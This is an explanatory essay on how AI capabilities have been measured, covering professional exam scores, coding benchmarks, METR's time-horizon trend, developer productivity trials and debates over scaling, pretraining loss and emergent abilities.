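Doctors in the United States must pass a three-step licensing exam, the USMLE, and need roughly 60% of the multiple-choice answers right at each step. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT was at or near the pass mark on all three. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on official practice material, and *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) added two later models. The last column of the table shows scores on MedQA, a widely used set of similar questions from unofficial sources.

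| Model | Date | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 55.1% | 59.1% | 60.9% | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 89.8% | 89.1% | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 91.6% | 92.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| o3 | May 2025 | – | – | – | 94.0% |

*Second Opinion Matters* (2025), by a different team, is the source of the o3 score, so the small drop after o1-preview probably means little. Progress was also less even than it appears in the table. GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview all scored about 81% on a second set of official practice questions for Step 3.

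Some exam questions can be answered without the image they refer to. About 13% of the questions in the sample exam refer to a photograph or chart. Nori and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could not see images, and it still got 75.5% of those questions right, because the patient's history often points to the most likely answer.

Both scale and later training appear to raise scores on medical exams. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) compared different sizes of Google's PaLM, and of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that scores rose strongly with size. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* found that ChatGPT beat InstructGPT by about 8% on average. The paper lists ChatGPT as having 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest InstructGPT. If that is right, the gain came from training rather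 than size.

Prompting alone could also produce large gains. A later version of GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA when the prompt included similar solved questions, the model wrote out its reasoning, and its answer was decided by a vote among several attempts. The original GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples. o1-preview did better still without these techniques, because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. It is not known whether o1-preview was also larger than GPT-4o.

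### Financial analysis, from ChatGPT to Gemini 3.0 Pro

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels. The first two are multiple choice, and the third adds written answers. The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so researchers have to estimate them. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023), the first study in this series, used reports from candidates, some of whom seemed to have passed Level I with 60.8% in 2019 and 66.7% in 2021. It set a cautious target of 70%.

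Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested old and new models on the same 980 mock exam questions. They required 70% overall at Level I, 60% at Level II and 63% at Level III, with an additional minimum for each topic at the first two levels. These are the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Version tested | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
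|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | January 2024 | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

ChatGPT failed every level, GPT-4 passed the first two, and all the later models passed all three. GPT-4's pass at Level II depended on the prompt. When it had to answer without reasoning, it scored 55.7% and failed.

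The written scores are the least trustworthy, because another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, graded them. Such graders tend to favour long answers. When Gemini 3.0 Pro was prompted to show its reasoning, its written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while its multiple-choice score fell slightly. In an earlier study, GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on written answers, 20 points lower than in the table. Patel and colleagues think that newer mock exams and a later version of the model explain the difference.

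DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most informative case for the role of scale. It is an updated version of DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining used about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, yet it beat GPT-4 by 16 points at Level II. Even if the GPT-4 estimate is several times too high, more training compute can hardly explain the gap, so better data, design and post-training must have contributed. How much each contributed is unknown. The same is true for GPT-5, which may have used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

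### Exam questions in the training data

A model can also get a question right because it saw the question during training, a problem called contamination. Outsiders can't easily check for it because only the developer has the full training data.

To check whether GPT-4 had trained on the exam questions, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched for them in the training text. It counted a single match as contamination. OpenAI found no contamination in the bar exam questions, but flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Without those questions, the LSAT score of the version that couldn't see images rose from 161 to 167, so contamination had not inflated it. But the method misses reworded questions, and OpenAI did not check the post-training data.

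A better test uses questions written after the training data were collected. Nori and colleagues used Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the cutoff date for o1-preview's training data. They tested the models in Japanese on 275 questions that had no images and only one correct answer. o1-preview got 98.2% right and GPT-4o 92.7%, while human candidates usually need about 80% to pass. Memorised questions therefore cannot explain o1-preview's medical scores. But new exams resemble old ones, so this result doesn't show how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

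No equally clean test exists for the CFA results. Patel and colleagues used recent, paywalled questions, but they could not rule out that paraphrased versions had appeared online.

### From passing the exam to doing the job

Professional exams test a sample of what a job requires, on the assumption that a person who has learned this much can also do the rest of the job. That assumption is weaker for a language model, which has read far more than any human candidate but may lack skills that every candidate has. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did worse on the written half of the exam, which is closer to what lawyers do. Katz and colleagues are much more optimistic, but still recommend human supervision because GPT-4 can invent sources and misread facts.

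There is a similar gap in medicine. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at combining images with a patient's history. But its accuracy on brain tumour scans was only moderate, and the paper described the model as "not quite ready for independent clinical use".

A more direct approach is to give models paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best AI agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Several models already available by then could pass all three CFA levels. The freelance projects and the CFA exams cover different professions, but a project requires a complete piece of work that a client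 would accept, while an exam breaks the work into short questions.

Scores on the index then rose quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Its table lists about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although that model has the highest training compute estimate in Our World in Data's figures.

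## Writing production code: from short functions to whole projects

Code is easier to grade than legal or medical work, because a computer can run it and check the result. But professional programmers do more than produce code that gives the right answer. They mostly change large programs that other people wrote, colleagues review their changes before users get them, and someone has to keep the code working for years. Each kind of work needs its own test:

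| Work | Test | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a function | The function gives the right output for sample inputs | The model can turn a clear description into correct code |
| Fixing a fault in an existing project | The project's own tests pass after the change | The model can repair a large program, though perhaps not in a way its maintainers would accept |
| Finishing a longer task alone | The result scores as well as a professional's | How long a well-defined task can be before the model usually fails |
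| Helping with daily work | A randomised trial with and without AI | Whether AI saves time for those people on those projects |
| Shipping and maintaining code | Reviewers accept it and it keeps working for users | The code is good enough to use in that one case |

### Completing a function

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the completed function on sample inputs and check the output.

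| Model | Parameters | Code in the training data | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | No special training on code | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of a mixed text collection | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | Further training on Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | Further training on Python | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | The same, plus correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

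The smaller Codex model beat GPT-J, which had 20 times as many parameters, so the choice of data mattered more here than size. By the $6ND$ rule, the larger Codex model's extra training on 100 billion tokens of code took $7.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP, only about 2% of GPT-3's training compute. Surprisingly, starting from a model already trained on ordinary text made training faster but did not improve the final result.

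Repeated attempts helped even more. Chen and colleagues generated $n=200$ solutions to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would be right:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ solutions that contain no correct one. If only one of 200 solutions is correct, a random selection of 100 has a 50% chance of including it. The larger Codex model's average success rate across all problems rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100.

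The problems varied widely in difficulty. The larger Codex model had a 90% chance per attempt of writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but only a 0.5% chance of writing one that unscrambles a text whose letters have been rotated in groups of three. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

These results assume that the tests are available to pick out a correct solution. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one correct solution for 77.5% of the problems. When the team instead chose the solution with the highest average log-probability per token, that solution was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

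### Fixing a fault in an existing project

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a harder test based on real faults. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

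The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program applies the change and runs the tests. The model succeeds only if the tests for the fault now pass and the tests of existing behavior, of which the median task has 51, still pass.

The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original fix changed about 33 lines on average. The models of 2023 could not process a whole project at once, so a search program selected files that shared words with the issue report. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. When the selection was limited to 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But poor search was not the main obstacle, because Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when the team gave it exactly the files that needed changing. Cutting those files down to the lines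 around the original fix raised this to only 5.9%.

Some tasks were unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague issue reports and software that was hard to set up. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the report never mentions, so a good repair fails. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of the tasks, which most developers then used. Scores on it are not directly comparable with those on the original.

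### How a coding agent works

Claude 2 had to write its fix in one go, without running any code. A coding agent works more like a programmer. It combines a language model with a program, often called a scaffold, that lets the model use a computer. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of available commands. The model writes a command, such as a search for the name of a function, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads the files it has found, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the prompt too, and the model tries again until it submits a result or reaches a limit on tokens or time. The model's parameters don't change during the task, so whatever it finds out about the project has to be in the prompt.

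*Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) mentions SWE-agent, an early system that shows how much the scaffold could add. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the original SWE-bench with the search program and 12.5% with SWE-agent. The model was the same, so the improvement came from letting it explore the project and test its changes.

After that, better models contributed more than better scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, gives every model only a command line. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 solved about 22% of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 about 74%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold and settings, so a more elaborate set-up added comparatively little.

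Newer models also make better use of the loop. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined failed runs by two OpenAI models. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of 32 for the reasoning model o1, though half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably contributed to this improvement, since a project's tests can supply the reward.

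Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly during 2025. One participant in a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 64% in April and 75% in August. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 because it had found more faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions during training. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) also reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, citing poor code quality and broken project conventions. So a score of 80% in late 2025 does not mean that a model could take over 80% of such repairs.

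### Measuring tasks by how long people need

Researchers learn little from a fixed test once models solve nearly all of it. Kwa and colleagues proposed a measure that can keep growing, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The team set each task's length $t$ to the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, and estimated the length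 of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $h$ is its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon for 80% success was 25 minutes, according to tdo. Together these imply

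$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)}\approx0.81$$

so the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. The success rate on an individual task can be quite different. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is not the time a model spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

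The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. From GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the points lie close to a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240, which amounts to growth of 3.4 times a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks, and ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated rates for single years:

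| Estimate | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | Long-run trend, larger task set | 196 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 143 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 only | about 185 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025 to August | about 135 days |

The two estimates for 2024 differ a lot because a single year includes few leading models. Even so, growth was probably faster in 2024 and 2025 than before.

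### What the time horizon leaves out

Half of attempts fail at the 50% horizon, a rate few employers would accept. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after reaching 50%.

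The human times are also uncertain. In the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all tasks look shorter or longer shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But stronger professionals might have worked on the harder tasks, which could distort the slope.

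A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that models moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Measuring long tasks became a serious problem in 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The larger set had 31 longer tasks, but people had been timed on only five of them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the larger set.

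The most important objection is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and require no knowledge of a particular company or project. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate. In a small experiment with real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task at GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would take a maintainer between 8 and 27 minutes.

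### The position in November 2026

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The week is a rough figure because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Faisal also writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gives seven.

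Models did less well when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. There was some progress on test design, where Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees on its own work, which was not limited to programming.

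The investor and author Ramez Naam takes a harsher view, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' results on real work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal's summary gives horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolations rely on a general index of test scores, so they are not METR's own measurements of these models. If the companies judged length by how long their own employees would take, the gap between contractors and maintainers could explain a good part of the difference. The difference would still matter to an employer, who wants to know how much of the existing staff's work a model can do.

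### Does AI make experienced developers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools speed up experienced developers. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

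Random assignment makes the study strong evidence about those developers and tools. The study also shows that programmers can badly misjudge how much time they save. But the developers knew their projects unusually well, so the models had less to contribute than they might for a newcomer. That familiarity also makes the result compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons, because METR measures those against people who have never seen the code.

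The follow-up, which METR published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead but was much less conclusive. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Many developers had also kept certain tasks out of the trial because they were no longer willing to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thought its estimates of the time saved were too low and decided to change the study's design.

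### Rewriting Bun

By mid-2026 some programmers were giving models far larger jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best documented. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, and had written it in Zig. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimated that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days.

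Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for errors. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the new code, which compiled and looked plausible, released memory that another part of the program still needed. When Sumner found a recurring problem, he changed the models' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

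According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation to Rust took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the code compile and pass Bun's tests. The tests include about a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked for both the old and new versions.

At normal prices, using the models would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original. The models wrote 690 million tokens, nearly 1,300 per original line, and much of that must have gone into reviews, corrections and reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's report that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Startup was 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

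This is much better evidence of production work than a test score, because the code replaced the original in a product that many people use. But it is a single success, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The project also suited AI unusually well, because the old program specified exactly what the new program should do, and a huge set of tests could check the new one. METR would not count it as one year-long task, since the models could translate most of the 1,448 files separately.

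Maintenance is harder to judge after half a year. Sumner had the models follow the old code closely so that his team would recognise the new version, which he planned to turn into more natural Rust later. Whether it is easier to maintain depends on how that work goes and how many memory errors still turn up.

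## Does scaling explain the gains? The argument premise by premise

People who credit scaling with the progress of AI usually reason like this:

1. Effective compute grew enormously.
2. More effective compute lowers a model's loss.
3. Lower loss brings useful abilities.
4. So the growth in effective compute produced capable general-purpose models.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute as in that year, with methods that are 10 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. Getting the same result with the old methods would have taken 1,000 times the reference year's compute.

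### A forecast from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he counted gains of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from training compute and 1 to 2 from better algorithms. He compared the improvement to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so he expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in total by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and a similar jump in ability. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do an AI researcher's work.

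The count leaves out what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model make better use of what it has learned, such as human feedback, written reasoning and tools. He also expected large gains from these changes and thought they would turn chatbots into agents.

Aschenbrenner's compute trend has held up so far. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and the highest estimate as of December 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, is 47 times that, an increase of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year over three and a half years. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, however, most Claude models of 2026 used under $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That would therefore be less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, whereas Aschenbrenner's trend would have given more than 50 times.

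His forecast of abilities has a year left to run, so it is too early to judge. Models could finish some week-long software tasks by November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 matched a professional on only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Designing tests of AI systems is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, and METR's staff considered the best AI-designed test only borderline usable.

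### How much effective compute grew

The training compute of the largest models grew roughly a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. The two main estimates of efficiency gains for language models are 22,000-fold, from a statistical study of past models, and 3,360-fold, from controlled experiments.

| Efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
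| 22,000x | 22 billion times | 6 + 4.34 = 10.34 | 42% |
| 3,360x | 3.4 billion times | 6 + 3.53 = 9.53 | 37% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 6.5, but this changes the share by only five percentage points, because 6.5 is less than one order of magnitude out of about ten. The first premise holds with either estimate, since compute alone grew a millionfold.

The two rows cover slightly different years. The 22,000 figure is for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012. If compute grew 4.4-fold a year over those eleven years, its total growth was 12-millionfold, and algorithms' share falls to 33%.

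These percentages are shares of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. They aren't shares of the improvement in ability, because one tenfold increase can improve a model far more than another. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 5% to 10% with ten times as much compute, and then from 10% to 80% with methods that are ten times as efficient. Each change accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, but the better methods brought nearly all of the improvement. If the developer had changed the methods first, the larger gain might have come with the added compute.

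Compute and algorithms also depend on each other. The 3,360-fold efficiency gain applies to a training run of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. At about $10^{16}$ FLOP, a millionth of that, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold. Most of the efficiency gain would therefore not have existed without the growth in compute. Crediting that part of the gain to compute cuts algorithms' share from 37% to 14%, and no measurement can settle whether it should be credited to compute or to algorithms.

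### Whether pretraining reached a limit

Part of the second premise is true by definition. Researchers calculate efficiency gains in pretraining from losses, so a method counts as more efficient only if it lowers the loss. The open question is whether loss kept falling as developers spent more on pretraining.

In late 2024 many people thought the gains from scaling had stopped. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that "we have but one internet," and that pretraining as people knew it would end because compute was growing and the supply of data was not.

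Outsiders had little evidence either way until two years later, when OpenAI published the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a basis for shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would promise not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

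The chart covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart. The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that perplexity fell by 2% a year at first and then by 14% a year. METR now says the decline sped up by a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet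 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

GPT-4.5 does not fit Sutskever's view, although the flat stretch seems to support it. This unusually large model from early 2025 had a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. These losses mean that GPT-4o gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40.5% (the geometric mean, $e^{-0.904}$), and GPT-4.5 gave it 41.6%. The gain is small, but it exceeds a year of progress at the trend of the time. So scaling up could still lower the loss, but OpenAI had good reason to go back to smaller models, which gave it more for its money.

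A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's pretraining gained little effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Aschenbrenner's trend would have given GPT-5.2 about 2.75 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that increase removes about two thirds of the loss above the floor. The loss fell by roughly another 0.1 after GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 was still at least 0.1 above the floor. If that 0.1 was the remaining third, the loss should have fallen by 0.2 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but on METR's fitted trend it fell by only about 0.06. The formula was fitted to other models and other text, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

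### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The faster fall could mean that research had sped up, perhaps because AI systems were helping with it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements and a lot of unused compute at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

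If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the decline should soon slow again as the backlog runs out, whereas faster research should keep the loss falling quickly. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right. A chart of loss against training compute would help more than one against release dates, because it would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI using more compute. Raschka (2026) asks for such a chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

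The measurement may also be at fault. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which doubts it. A small set of code from one company could happen to suit some models better than others.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokens are on average 5% longer, a model that predicts the same page equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, for example 0.904 instead of 0.861. That difference of 0.043 would cancel out about two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change could therefore make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

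Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov's conclusions hardly changed with the choice of text. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data more sharply than the makers of the open models.

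Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in December 2026, show no such long plateau. They start with Claude 1 in 2023. Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November. The last has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

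If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too, and OpenAI's should not have started falling again. OpenAI's loss did plateau, but because of the company's own choices and difficulties. Anthropic's falling loss and modest compute also suggest that better methods produced much of its improvement, though confirming this would require knowing how much compute it used for each point on its curve.

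### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The third premise would be of little use if abilities appeared at unpredictable points as the loss fell. GPT-3's two-digit addition seemed to do this. The model with 13 billion parameters got 15% of answers right, and the one with 175 billion got 77%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On the MMLU exam questions, for example, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing. Models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far above chance.

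Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Let the average loss on those tokens halve each time compute grows tenfold. If the model gives each correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$, the chance that all ten are right is $e^{-10L}$:

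| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

The chance of a correct token rises steadily, but the score on whole answers stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the jump look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the second model has about a 50% chance of getting none right, in which case it looks no better than the first.

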